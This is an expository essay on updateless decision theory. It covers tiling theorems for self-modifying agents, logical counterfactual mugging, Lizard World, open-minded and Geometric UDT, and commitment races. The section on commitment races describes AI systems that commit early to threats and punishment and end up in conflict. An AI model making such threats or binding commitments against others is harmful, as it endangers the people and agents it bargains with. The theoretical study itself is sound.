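The proof is correct under E₀, where leaving the code alone and paying is worth $4,950 and no policy that involves rewriting is worth more. It is also correct under E₁, where the three policies that end in payment are worth −$100, the one that ends in refusal is worth $0, and no rewriting policy beats the best policy that leaves the code alone. So the theorem holds for both the early and the late self, even though the early self wants to bind the late one to paying.

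Theorem 1 compares rewriting with the best policy in the table, assuming that the agent will carry that policy out. An agent that recalculates with E₁ will not. If it leaves its code alone, it will refuse when asked to pay, which is the policy in the second row and is worth $0 under E₀. The early self can therefore either rewrite its code, which is worth $4,950, or leave it alone, which is worth nothing. The table also includes leaving the code alone and paying, but this agent has no way to do that.

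The third theorem breaks down at its last step. Knowledge of Decision Procedure requires the agent to be certain that its later choice will maximise E₀, but that choice will maximise E₁. If the early self foresees this, the assumption is false and the agent will want to rewrite itself. If it wrongly expects its later self to keep using E₀, the assumption holds, because it concerns only what the agent believes. The theorem then correctly implies that the agent sees no need for change, but this agent is a naive chooser that is content with its code and will refuse Omega. An agent's lack of desire to modify itself is therefore good evidence of temporal consistency only if the agent is right about how it will decide.

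An agent can be stable without keeping its beliefs fixed. Theorem 1 also holds for any agent whose later choices together form a policy that is best under E₀, whatever distribution it used to make them. An agent that updates on new theorems meets this condition in a straight bet on the digit, because the best policy under E₀ is then to act on the latest theorems.

The theorem also covers the remedy that Slepnev and Demski proposed. Since memory counts as part of the observation, an agent that has stored a proof observes "asked for money, with a proof that the digit is zero". If it follows the policy that was best under E₀, it pays, and by Theorem 1 its early self has no reason to interfere. So a logically updateless agent does tile if it has a fixed prior that assigns a sensible value to every policy, including policies for what to do after proving things that are unlikely under the prior,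 but such a prior is hard to obtain.

### Beliefs as observations

Demski and colleagues take up this difficulty in the last part of their paper, where they offer conjectures instead of theorems. They start from a logical inductor, an agent whose knowledge at a given moment includes both the theorems it has proved and all the rough estimates it has drawn from them. They therefore replace the observation with the agent's entire list of beliefs, expressed as prices, so that a policy assigns an action to every such list the inductor might come to have.

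An early inductor cannot easily evaluate such a policy, because at any stage it has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that states a complete list of later prices is far longer than any it has priced. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished *Bayesian logical induction* addresses this by assigning probabilities to these long sentences according to two main rules. First, conditional on a later price list being Q, the probability of any statement φ is the price Q gives it. Second, today's price for φ must equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by each list's probability.

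For example, the agent may assign "the digit is zero" a probability of 0.5 today and expect that to become 0.9 or 0.1 tomorrow, with equal chance. If it rises to 0.9, the agent has in effect observed tomorrow's list and done an ordinary Bayesian update on it. The change from E₀ to E₁ is then an event that E₀ had already assigned a probability, and an updateless agent can plan for it.

But the rules leave too much open. An agent that is certain its prices will never change also satisfies them. It would give any actual change a probability of zero, so its plans for what to do after a change would carry no weight in its decisions. The agent must also be able to evaluate a supposition such as "on reaching price list Q, I pay". Demski and colleagues suggest further conditions to help. One is that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values. Another, due to Martín Soto,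 is that an agent that believes a general law should believe its instances, however long the sentences that express them. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these conditions would let UDT 1.0 tile under mathematical uncertainty. An earlier attempt by Soto and Demski, in 2023, produced a version of UDT that they did not think very good, and no tiling theorem.

Even then, the agent would judge policies by an inductor's early prices, which can be almost anything. They want a prior that lets the agent use later information wherever this does no harm. Their example is a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely at first. The agent watches some practice tosses before the one that counts. On that toss, Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands heads, and pays $100 if it lands tails and the agent would have paid on heads. If ten practice tosses all land heads, the probability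 of another head is 11/12.

If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those ten heads, paying is worth 1/12 × $100 − 11/12 × $10, or about −$0.83, and UDT 1.1 refuses. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen in practice, the evidence makes no difference and UDT 1.1 pays. UDT 1.1 therefore uses the evidence exactly when Omega uses it to reason about the alternative case, in line with Diffractor's principle.

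In general, for any supposition φ about what the agent does,

E[ u | φ ] = Σ P(o | φ) × E[ u | φ, o ],

summing over possible observations o. If φ has almost no effect on the probabilities of the observations, or on the payoffs after any observation but one, then the agent will choose as if it had updated on that one. This is a precise form of the rule that an isolated problem causes no conflict. Demski and colleagues do not know how to guarantee it when the observations are the agent's own changing beliefs.

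### Work since the paper

*Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result for decision theory based on logical induction and credits it to "Sam", presumably Eisenstat, but does not state the result. The most direct follow-up to the third theorem is *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned online manuscript whose proofs should be read with some caution. It shows that if the agent is wrong by at most ε about the value of its future best choice, then rewriting its code is better than leaving it alone by at most ε. It also argues that the average error tends to zero if the agent repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns what each pair of responses yields.

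That would remove the most implausible of the five assumptions, but it doesn't help with the digit of pi. The manuscript values both rewriting and staying the same at the prices of a single round, on the grounds that an updateless agent does not revalue its policy later. This assumes away the step from E₀ to E₁. The manuscript leaves open what happens when the successor has its own inductor, so that there are two sets of prices.

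Demski was still looking for his next tiling theorem in February 2026, when he wrote *Coherent Care*. He argues that UDT picks the best policy for any well-specified problem in which the agent's probabilities match the problem's own, but only once someone has supplied a prior. Causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's current beliefs. He calls UDT's need for a prior "a real cost of UDT", and he leaves open, among other questions, which mathematical truths the prior should already include. It is hard to say what matching probabilities would be for a digit of pi, since the digit has only one value.

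In his research plan for 2026, Abram Demski turns to agents that do update, according to his page on the site of MATS, a research mentoring program. He plans to model human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and to study when the first should trust the second.

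## What does an agent lose if it never acts on what it has proved?

According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant of anything, because for such an agent learning means reacting to new information the way its past self would have wanted. He rejects the reading, which people sometimes adopt, that UDT recommends avoiding information such as how the coin landed or which digit the program computes. An agent offered a straight bet on a digit of pi will calculate the digit and use the answer, because its prior ranks that policy highest.

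Martín Soto agreed, but thought the difficulty remained, because the past self has to use the beliefs it has at the time to decide which information to respond to. Agents with different priors will decide differently, and some will decide badly. An updateless agent can prove any number of theorems and use most of them, but it cannot overrule its earlier self's decision about which ones to use, even if that self knew almost nothing.

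### Paying for the same digit every week

Demski opens *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* with a mugging that repeats every week forever. Omega tosses a coin once, it lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. The agent pays. Each week after that, Omega asks for another $100 because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated the agent on tails and given the agent $10,000 for every week in which the simulated agent paid.

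Under the prior, each payment is worth the usual $4,950, whatever the week. (Demski has the agent discount later weeks to keep the total finite, but this affects both branches equally.) So the agent keeps paying forever for the sake of a world in which the coin landed the other way. It has paid $10,400 after two years and $500,000 by week 5,000.

Demski then replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi. The sums don't change, but the agent now pays every week to benefit a world it can prove is contradictory. He asks whether that world keeps feeling "just as real" as time passes.

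Readers disagreed about this example. Wei Dai saw nothing wrong with UDT's answer. Another reader thought it was just a single mugging with a recurring payment, and a third would pay forever if the mugging depended on the coin but never if it depended on the digit. Demski came to think that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition. That seems right, since an agent that trusts its prior has no more reason to stop paying in week 100 than in week 1, and an argument for stopping would have to show that something is wrong with the prior.

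### Lizard World

A decision problem usually specifies probabilities, which we give to the agent as its prior. A more realistic agent starts out knowing little, learns about the world for a while, and becomes confident that it is facing Omega. UDT will then pay only if nothing else in the original prior outweighs Omega's offer. Demski considers it a large assumption that nothing does. An agent that has to learn about an unfamiliar world needs a broad prior, which gives some probability to very strange worlds.

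His example is Lizard World, where the inhabitants value updateful behavior for its own sake. They richly reward an agent whose policy agrees with what an updateful agent would do. Let q be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the reward. If the agent is otherwise on Earth, playing Nesov's game with Omega once, then:

Policy of paying: (1 − q) × $4,950

Policy of refusing: q × R

Demski sets q at 1/2, so the agent refuses Omega if the lizards offer any reward above $4,950. If q is one in a thousand, the reward has to exceed about $4.9 million, and if it is one in a million, about $5 billion. A broad prior includes lizards that offer this much. The agent then refuses Omega even though it can see that it is on Earth and has never met a lizard.

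The arithmetic is the same as for No-mega, the imaginary being that pays people who would have refused Omega. Demski argues that such hypotheses can interfere with learning in general. Suppose the lizards pay $1 million to anyone who would never carry an umbrella on Earth, and q is one in a thousand. Going without an umbrella then gains the agent $1,000 in expectation, so on Earth it will never carry one unless a lifetime of getting wet would cost it more than about $1,000. An updateful agent that knows it is on Earth buys an umbrella. If the lizards pay enough for disregarding a theorem, the updateless agent can prove the theorem and still build bridges as though it were false.

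Dai objected that ordinary Bayesian agents have a similar problem. An agent that assigns enough probability to a God who rewards people after death for never eating apples will not eat apples. Demski agreed, but thought that UDT was significantly worse off because its choices can depend both on hypotheses like this one, which its evidence cannot rule out during its lifetime, and on hypotheses that its evidence has already ruled out.

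Another reader pointed out that for every world that rewards some behavior there may be one that punishes it, and only an imbalance between them would affect the agent. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, and now claimed only that, with a broad prior not designed to avoid the problem, imaginary alternatives would probably influence the agent in many situations more than what it knows about its own branch. This weaker claim is hard to dismiss, because the strange worlds would all cancel out only by a remarkable coincidence.

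### Two ways to require learning

Demski proposes two conditions that would rule out this kind of stubbornness. Here P₀ is the agent's starting prior, and Pₙ is what that prior would become if the agent updated it on everything it had learned by time n.

- **Learning-UDT.** For every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility under Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning.** At each time t, the agent follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) keeps growing without limit as t increases.

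Learning-UDT still requires the agent to satisfy P₀, since n can be zero, but the agent must also satisfy P₁, P₂ and every later prior. This is possible only if all these priors eventually recommend the same actions. In the endless mugging they never do, because P₀ recommends paying every week and any prior that includes the toss recommends refusing. In Lizard World, P₀ recommends refusing, and a prior that knows the agent is on Earth recommends paying. No decision procedure can satisfy the condition in these cases. Learning-UDT therefore restricts the starting prior, which must not give such worlds too much weight. Demski leaves open whether any prior can meet this restriction and still be rich enough for the agent to learn about counterfactual muggings.

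Eventual Learning allows the agent to abandon P₀. Suppose f(t) is t/10, rounded down, and the agent sees the coin land in week 10. Its prior does not include the toss until week 100. By then it has paid 90 times, for a total of $9,000, and would have received $900,000 if the coin had landed heads. It refuses to pay from then on. If Omega instead tosses a fresh coin every week, the agent can go on paying, because a toss in week t does not affect its prior until week 10t. Meanwhile, the prior includes more and more of Omega's past behavior, so the agent can learn what game it is playing. Demski wanted an agent to learn to pay when the coins are independent, so f has to grow slowly. Setting f(t) = t also satisfies Eventual Learning, but makes the agent fully updateful.

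Policy selection follows the same pattern, since at stage n the agent chooses its program using its beliefs from stage f(n). Suppose Omega asks about the same digit once a week, and the inductor settles that digit at stage 500. An agent with f(n) = √n stops paying in week 250,000, after about 4,800 years, and one with f(n) = log₂ n stops after roughly 10¹⁵⁰ weeks. Both learn eventually, but the condition doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn within any particular lifetime.

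Demski uses Eventual Learning to show a conflict, without insisting that rationality requires it. Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the theory of learning agents, put the conflict more strongly in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. She argued that an agent cannot both learn and keep perfectly to its prior, because learning means eventually moving to something like a posterior, and an agent that does so stops acting for the sake of the worlds it has ruled out. She compared this to the problem of traps, which are irreversible mistakes. A cautious agent has to rely on its prior to avoid traps, so it will miss some opportunities that it could have discovered only by taking the risk.

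### Possibilities the prior left out

A prior can also omit a possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin asked what an updateless agent should do when it later thinks of such a possibility. A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its plan, while an *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of the new possibility. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

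Their example is a game of chicken in which Alice faces a predictor. The predictor moves first, but it has already foreseen how Alice will respond to each move. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it goes straight, and −10 if they crash. She plans to go straight whatever happens, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve. Instead it goes straight. It now occurs to her that some predictors might be crazy and go straight no matter what. Let p be the probability that, as she now sees it, she should have given to this at the start:

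Policy of always going straight: p × (−10) + (1 − p) × 0 = −10p

Policy of swerving if the predictor goes straight: −1

Alice should swerve if p is above 1/10. With p at 1/2, an open-minded Alice compares an expected payoff of −5 for going straight with −1 for swerving, so she swerves, while a closed-minded Alice crashes. With p at 1/20, the expected payoff of going straight is −0.5, so the open-minded Alice goes straight even though the other car is coming at her. An updateful Alice would swerve in both cases, because she has seen the car and going straight would mean a crash. Open-mindedness therefore changes the prior without conditioning it on what Alice has seen.

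It also makes her open to manipulation. A normal predictor can go straight, knowing that this will make Alice think of the crazy kind and swerve. She then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues define another version of the theory that keeps the old plan whenever changing it would leave the agent exploitable, but in this game an agent following that version drives into crazy predictors. Macé and colleagues prefer to tolerate the exploitation, arguing that if Alice endorses her new prior, she has to accept the policy that is best under it.

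They leave logical uncertainty to future work, and a proof usually doesn't count as a new possibility in their sense. Alice may have been aware all along that the digit could be zero. Demski uses the term more widely. The LessWrong topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which he edited in May 2026, describes a theory that allows some changes in probabilities, which could include a revised probability for a digit of pi, without fully updating on evidence.

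### Not knowing which prior is one's own

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* includes a conversation with an imaginary Bayesian, who holds that an agent has to trust its own prior because it has no better description of the world. Demski replies with a thought experiment in which people know exactly what they value and can build a machine that runs UDT with any prior they like. With a very broad prior, the machine would make sacrifices for Lizard World. It would turn down muggings that its makers would have wanted it to accept if its prior included too much information. The Bayesian concludes that the makers should give the machine exactly their own prior.

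But nobody can write down their own prior. Suppose the machine's makers have narrowed theirs down to two candidates, and the machine will be able to find out which is correct. Candidate A gives Lizard World no chance, and candidate B gives it a probability of 1/2. An even mixture of the two gives it 1/4, so any reward above 3 × $4,950 = $14,850 will make the machine refuse Omega. It will keep refusing even after it learns that its makers' prior is A, which gives Lizard World no chance. Its makers would clearly want it to update on which prior is theirs. Demski thinks we are in the same position as the machine, because we are still working out which prior we endorse, and so we should revise our prior as we find out.

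Slepnev did not see why this required updating. Suppose one envelope contains $100, another costs $10,000 to open, and a long computation would reveal which is which. A UDT agent will run the computation and open the envelope with $100, or open neither if it doesn't have time. Demski answered that this works only when the rewards under each hypothesis depend only on what the agent does in that hypothesis's own world. Diffractor had noticed that some hypotheses don't meet this condition, and called them *nosy neighbors*. Lizard World is one, since the rewards there depend on what the agent would do on Earth.

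Soto worried that an environment could punish an agent for updating on "which prior I endorse" as easily as for updating on anything else. Demski was willing to exclude such environments from his theorems, provided that the resulting theory still handled them reasonably well. He suggested that in the endless mugging the agent could pay for a while and then stop, gaining some of the benefit without losing too much in one branch. Soto replied that in any single decision the agent still has to choose between using what it knows and keeping to its earlier plan. They are probably both right, since an agent can pay sometimes and refuse at other times only if it faces the same request repeatedly.

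### Does updating bring back the wish to self-modify?

The imaginary Bayesian also objects that an agent that updates at all will be temporally inconsistent, and so will want to rewrite itself to be updateless. This is true of Eventual Learning, because learning slowly only delays the disagreement between the agent's earlier and later selves. The agent with f(t) = t/10 stops paying in week 100, but before the toss it would have valued every later payment at $4,950 and would gladly have committed itself to keep paying.

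Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that UDT avoids the same trouble, though he and colleagues have since sketched such proofs for some cases. He also argued that an agent with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself anyway, out of ignorance. He reasoned that a rational agent could see, as he did, that UDT has trouble learning.

Their first theorem, that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself under Policy Fairness, counts against this second reply. Lizard World satisfies Policy Fairness because the lizards reward a policy regardless of how the agent arrived at it. An agent that believes in the lizards therefore doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, even while it refuses Omega on Earth. (An agent that cannot evaluate all its policies might still rewrite itself, as Demski expected.) So an agent can be stable with a terrible prior. This undermines Demski's reply but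 strengthens his main complaint that a reason derived from the prior need not be a *good* reason.

The Bayesian also argues that an agent that expects its later beliefs to be more accurate doesn't need to replace its prior, because it can treat those beliefs as information and plan to use them. Demski answered that the agent would have to consider all the ways its later beliefs might turn out, and those beliefs may be too large to fit inside its present mind. Adopting new beliefs when they arrive could take much less computation than planning for all of them in advance. But he worried that this defence still treats an agent that never updates as the ideal, which real agents can only approximate.

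Macé and colleagues considered when an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded, and thought that at least one of three things would have to be true: open-mindedness takes more computing, the agent expects it to lead to beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse, or others respond differently to an agent that cannot change its mind. The third gives a driver in a game of chicken a reason to become closed-minded, because the other driver is more likely to swerve if they know the first cannot reconsider.

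### Letting hypotheses bargain

If an agent should partly ignore its prior, it needs a way to decide how much to ignore. Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested to Demski that the agent could treat the hypotheses in its prior as parties to a negotiation over its policy. In a toy version, the agent starts with $500, and Omega will ask for $100 five times on the same coin. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches, rather than its average wealth. This follows John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no deal. Demski assumes that having no deal would leave both branches with nothing.

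| Times the agent pays | Wealth in the branch that benefits | Wealth in the branch that pays | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

UDT would pay all five times, since each payment raises the average. Under the bargain the agent pays twice and then stops. Demski admitted that this was hand-wavy. The agent in the branch that pays gets nothing in return, so it would have no reason to make the deal unless the deal were part of a larger one.

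*Geometric UDT* (2025) gives a definite proposal. Its main example is a powerful machine whose makers are unsure whether they value puppies or rainbows, and think each equally likely. The machine can find out which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if the makers value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The wrong choice is worth nothing. Finding out first is therefore worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows is worth only 50, so a machine using UDT finds out first, as Slepnev would expect.

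But suppose both hypotheses are nosy neighbors. If the makers value rainbows, they also value any rainbows the machine would have made had they valued puppies, and the same goes for puppies. Always making rainbows is now worth ½ × (100 + 100) = 100. Finding out what the makers value and then making it is still worth 95, so UDT makes rainbows whatever it learns about its makers.

Geometric UDT takes an updateful agent's policy as its fallback, which here means making whatever the makers turn out to value. It then selects the policy with the greatest product of gains over that fallback under the two hypotheses. Always making rainbows would raise utility under the rainbow hypothesis from 100 to 200 but lower it under the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 0, so it is not an acceptable bargain. No other policy improves on the fallback under both hypotheses, so the machine keeps to the fallback.

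A reader answered that if the makers don't mind which world their favourite things are in, the machine should make rainbows, because it can make more of them with the same resources. Demski thought this would be right for people who care about both things, but that people who are unsure what their one true set of values is should want a policy that serves those values either way. His claim that Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever these are, is too strong, because if the makers value rainbows, UDT gives them 200 and Geometric UDT gives them 100. Geometric UDT guarantees only that they do at least as well as they would with an updateful machine.

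Demski acknowledges that the method works badly when two hypotheses are exactly opposed, so that any gain for one is a loss for the other. The product can then never rise above zero, even if some change would benefit every other hypothesis. A very broad prior may contain an opposite for every hypothesis it includes.

The method also seems to fail logical counterfactual mugging under some ways of dividing the prior into hypotheses. If "the digit is zero" and "the digit is one" are separate hypotheses, the agent never pays, because its fallback is to refuse Omega and paying would lose $100 under the first hypothesis. If a single hypothesis covers both values of the digit, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 under that hypothesis, and the agent pays. Demski suggests weighting the hypotheses by their probabilities to make the division matter less, but no weight can turn the $100 loss under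 the first hypothesis into a gain.

### Information that the predictor leaves alone

An agent can use some information without any compromise, namely whatever the predictor holds fixed, as Diffractor's principle says. The proof is short. Let x be something the agent could learn before it chooses a policy, and let V(q, x) be the expected payoff of policy q when x is the case. Suppose this payoff depends only on what the agent does given the actual x, and never on what it would have done had x been different. Then

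max over q of Σ P(x) × V(q, x) ≤ Σ P(x) × [ max over q of V(q, x) ],

summing over the possible values of x. On the left, the agent chooses one policy without knowing x. On the right, it learns x first. The right side can never be smaller, because an agent that knows x can still choose the policy it would have chosen in ignorance.

In Diffractor's two-bit mugging, with its $2 reward and $1 payment, the value of looking at the first bit depends on what Omega does with that bit when it considers the case where the second is 0:

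| Policy | Omega leaves the first bit as it is | Omega sets the first bit to 0 as well |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay when asked | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay only if the first bit is 1 | $0.625 | −$0.125 |

If Omega sets the first bit to 0 as well, an agent that pays only on a 1 never earns the reward. It still loses $1 whenever the first bit is 1 and the second is 0, which happens one time in eight.

If the predictor changes one distant digit of pi and nothing else, an agent can safely act on nearly all of mathematics, although it may be hard to keep a false digit from affecting anything else. This does not help with the endless mugging, because the alternative case changes the coin or digit that the agent would like to treat as settled. It also does not help with Lizard World, where the lizards want to know what the agent would do on Earth, so "I am on Earth" is true in the case they consider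 and false in their own world. To ignore the lizards, the agent would have to decide that its original prior gave them too much weight, and UDT provides no way to do that.

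## Could an agent be updateless about observations only?

An agent might avoid part of this trouble by keeping its prior about the world fixed while updating its beliefs about mathematics. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, describes a trade-off between using what one learns and keeping to plans made before learning it, and holds that this applies to theorems as much as to coin flips. One reader replied that it is natural to treat the two differently, with an agent that keeps its original probabilities for how a coin lands or which world it is in but accepts every theorem it proves.

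Dai's original UDT already behaves this way if its "mathematical intuition" improves with time. It is the agent that Demski showed to be temporally inconsistent, so the proposal is to keep that agent and put up with the inconsistency. Its choices fall between those of the two extremes:

| Problem | Updates on everything | Updates on theorems only | Updates on nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging with a coin | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
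| Mugging with a digit that Omega announces | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Mugging with a digit that the agent calculates | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Straight bet on a digit | Calculates, then bets | Calculates, then bets | Calculates, then bets |

(The third row assumes that the digit is zero and that Omega alters the copy's calculation. The last column assumes a prior that leaves the digit uncertain.)

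### The case for accepting every theorem

The reader's two main reasons were that this agent is never discouraged from thinking clearly and that it still cooperates in the prediction problems that come up in real life. Many of these problems depend on something the agent sees. In Meacham's problem with two transparent boxes, the contents of the boxes are an observation, so the agent takes only the second box even if it looks empty. The predictor expects this, so the agent usually finds $1,000,000 there.

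The agent does badly in logical counterfactual mugging, but the reader couldn't see why such situations would be common. An agent that expected one could commit itself in another way, such as by building a second agent that pays. EDT agents would have to do something similar in a world full of transparent Newcomb problems. The reader saw the appeal of treating logical and empirical uncertainty alike, but thought fixing one's mathematical beliefs had such messy consequences that accepting every theorem looked good by comparison.

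The case for being updateless about observations only is stronger than the reader made it. An agent that accepts theorems needs no logical prior, and nobody has constructed a satisfactory one. Omega can also test how such an agent would respond to an observation without changing its program. If Omega doesn't interfere with the copy's calculation, accepting theorems is the best policy even in the logical mugging.

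An agent that is updateless only about observations still has some of the problems of updatelessness. In the endless mugging, it stops paying once it has calculated the digit, but it pays forever if Omega uses a coin instead. Accepting theorems also doesn't help it with Lizard World, because "I am on Earth" is an observation.

### Calculating a digit or reading it off a screen

Soto objected that there is no sharp distinction between computed and observed facts. He appealed to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that we cannot cleanly separate statements that are true by meaning alone from statements that depend on how the world is. On Quine's view, we test our beliefs against experience together, as a web that includes mathematics.

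The reader answered that a prior over possible universes and an observation channel are enough to distinguish observations, which arrive through the channel, from computations, which the agent does internally. Another participant pointed to a difference that Quine's argument does not remove. An agent with unlimited computing power would still need observations to find out which of many consistent worlds it is in, but it would have nothing left to learn about pi. Soto conceded that the philosophical problem might not matter in practice.

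The reader's definition does draw a line, but where it falls depends on the agent's design. Suppose the agent reads the digit from a calculator it trusts completely. The digit has come through the observation channel, so the agent keeps its probability of 1/2 and pays Omega. If the same circuit is inside the agent's own processor, the result counts as a theorem and the agent refuses. Before either calculation, the agent values the first arrangement at $4,950 and the second at nothing. An agent that foresees the mugging would therefore pay up to $4,950 to have its pi program moved from its own processor to an external calculator.

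One could also treat the agent's own proofs as observations of what its hardware has done, since hardware sometimes fails. Every theorem would then depend on an observation, and the agent would have none left to accept. Drawing a line between observations and theorems seems workable as an engineering choice, but it is hard to see as a principle of rationality.

### What the agent gives up

The cable example also weakens the claim about clear thinking. The agent never has to disregard a proof it has, but it can have a reason not to look for one. An agent with a fixed logical prior would have no such reason, because calculating the digit would not change whether it paid.

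The claim about everyday prediction problems needs a similar qualification. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent can run the predictor's calculation, so it learns what is in the opaque box by reasoning rather than by observation. An agent that accepts every theorem will then take both boxes and get $1,000. Weak predictors are not unusual, since people trying to predict one another are an example. But to run a person's reasoning, the agent would need far more detail about that person than it usually has, so the claim probably holds in most ordinary cases.

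Soto also saw a difficulty with committing by other means, because the agent has to choose its commitment before doing the thinking that would show whether it is wise. Learning everything first and then deciding which information to use doesn't solve this. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, the agent loses the benefit of planning in ignorance, and if it doesn't, the agent is simply being updateless.

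The difficulty would disappear if the agent knew which situations it would face. Soto imagines an agent that will need a certain digit of pi only if a quiz show host asks for it. The agent could commit to calculating the digit on the show, giving the answer, and then forgetting it, so that it stays ignorant for every other purpose. Or, if it knew that ignorance would help only with Omega, it could commit to paying Omega and use the digit everywhere else. Real agents seldom know which situations they will face, or even which facts they could learn.

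The reader did not dispute this. They meant building another agent as a patch for some situations, and were willing to lose some value and accept a theory that fails some of the usual tests. That position is consistent, even though the agent is not. How much value the agent loses depends on how often it faces something like a logical mugging.

### Commitment races

Soto agreed that Omega's game would be rare, but thought that agents who bargain could often be in an equivalent position. He had in mind the problem described in Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), which considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such agents give in to credible threats, and they make threats when they expect others to give in. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to.

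The game of chicken shows how this works. Let the payoffs be as follows, with Alice's first:

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Alice goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose Alice finds out what Bob will do and then makes her best reply. If Bob knows this, he commits to going straight, and she swerves and gets −1. If she had committed to going straight before thinking about him, and Bob had found out and made his best reply, she would have got 1. Knowing Bob's plan hurts her because he can count on her to act on it.

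Alice can learn Bob's plan without seeing his car, by simulating him or just thinking about the incentives of the game. This is why *The Commitment Races problem* says that "first" and "later" refer to how much each agent has worked out about the other when it commits, not to clock time. Alice may therefore decide to stop thinking and commit at once.

Let p be the probability she gives to Bob's still being undecided, in which case he will learn of her commitment and swerve. Otherwise he has already committed to going straight. Assume also that if both drivers wait, both swerve. Then:

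Commit now: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10

Wait and reply: p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−1) = p − 1

Committing is better if p is above 0.9. If Alice and Bob each think the other is 95% likely to be undecided, both commit, each expecting a payoff of 0.45, and both get −10. They would have got 0 if both had waited. Each made the right choice by its own prior. Soto says it is unclear how common such priors are.

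Agents can also end up fighting while trying to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that commit early to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One uses Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose that if the first party gains x, with x between 50 and 100, the second can gain 200 − 2x, and that neither can gain more than 100. Nash's solution gives them 50 and 100, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 67 each. If each party has committed to the solution that favours it, they fight because each sees the other's demand as bullying.

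Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments all at once. An agent that fixes its logical prior also fixes its beliefs about what other agents' programs will do, perhaps before it has thought much about them. He says he resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

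An agent that accepts every theorem instead swerves in this game if it works out that Bob has committed to going straight, so it does not crash into opponents it has understood. Soto's reader seems to have had this in mind in writing that commitment races would then "bottom out in a reasonable way". But Bob gains 1 at the agent's expense by committing first, and Soto doubted that everyone else would forgo this advantage. The reader asked for a realistic case of bargaining in which logical updatelessness helps, because Soto's own discussion seemed to show it leading to terrible decisions. Chicken supports both of them, since Bob does well against an agent that deduces his plan and yields, but very badly against another Bob.

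Another reader thought that a properly updateless agent should never be in such a race. If learning Bob's plan makes Alice worse off, she must be using the information badly. On learning that he will go straight, she could go straight herself just often enough to make him regret it. If she does so with probability s, Bob's expected payoff is

(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−10) = 1 − 11s,

which is below the 0 he would get if both swerved once s exceeds 1/11. With s at 0.1, Bob expects −0.1 and Alice expects −1.9, compared with −1 if she always gave way. The threat is worth making if Bob foresees it and backs down. Alice also has to be updateless about what she deduces, because if she simply made her best reply to the theorem that Bob goes straight, she would swerve.

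Soto replied that Bob might respond to Alice's policy by committing to punish policies like hers. Whether her threat works would depend on what Bob believed before he began thinking about her, which she does not control. An updateless agent cooperates with its own earlier and later selves because they all use the same prior. Two different agents may have very different priors, so both can be fully updateless and still crash.

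Greater intelligence does not clearly solve this. Soto points out that a player that gets better at Go will find it easier to beat a given person, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. He thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligent AIs would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or would easily avoid commitment races with one another. He is also unsure which kind of agent would last longer. An agent that bets heavily on its prior may be ruined if the prior is wrong, while one that always gives the best reply to what others do may lose most of its resources to bullies. A reader suggested that people want something from decision theory that it cannot deliver with several players. Soto agreed that the obstacle was fundamental, but thought that practical measures might greatly reduce its effects.

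### How the dispute stands

Wei Dai had already written in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that he was no longer sure his own theory was on the right track, and that its real lesson might be how many open problems decision theory has. His list includes commitment races, the lack of a clear way to make logical updatelessness work, and how to define logical counterfactuals. He later added that UDT had looked more like a clear advance early on, when it seemed to solve several problems at once and nobody knew how long the others would stay open.

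In one of his puzzles, 90% of a population are UDT agents and 10% are CDT agents, and random pairs who cannot tell which kind they have met play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the UDT agents all cooperate, they average 1.8, which is better than the 1 they would get by all defecting. But the CDT agents, who always defect, average 2.8.

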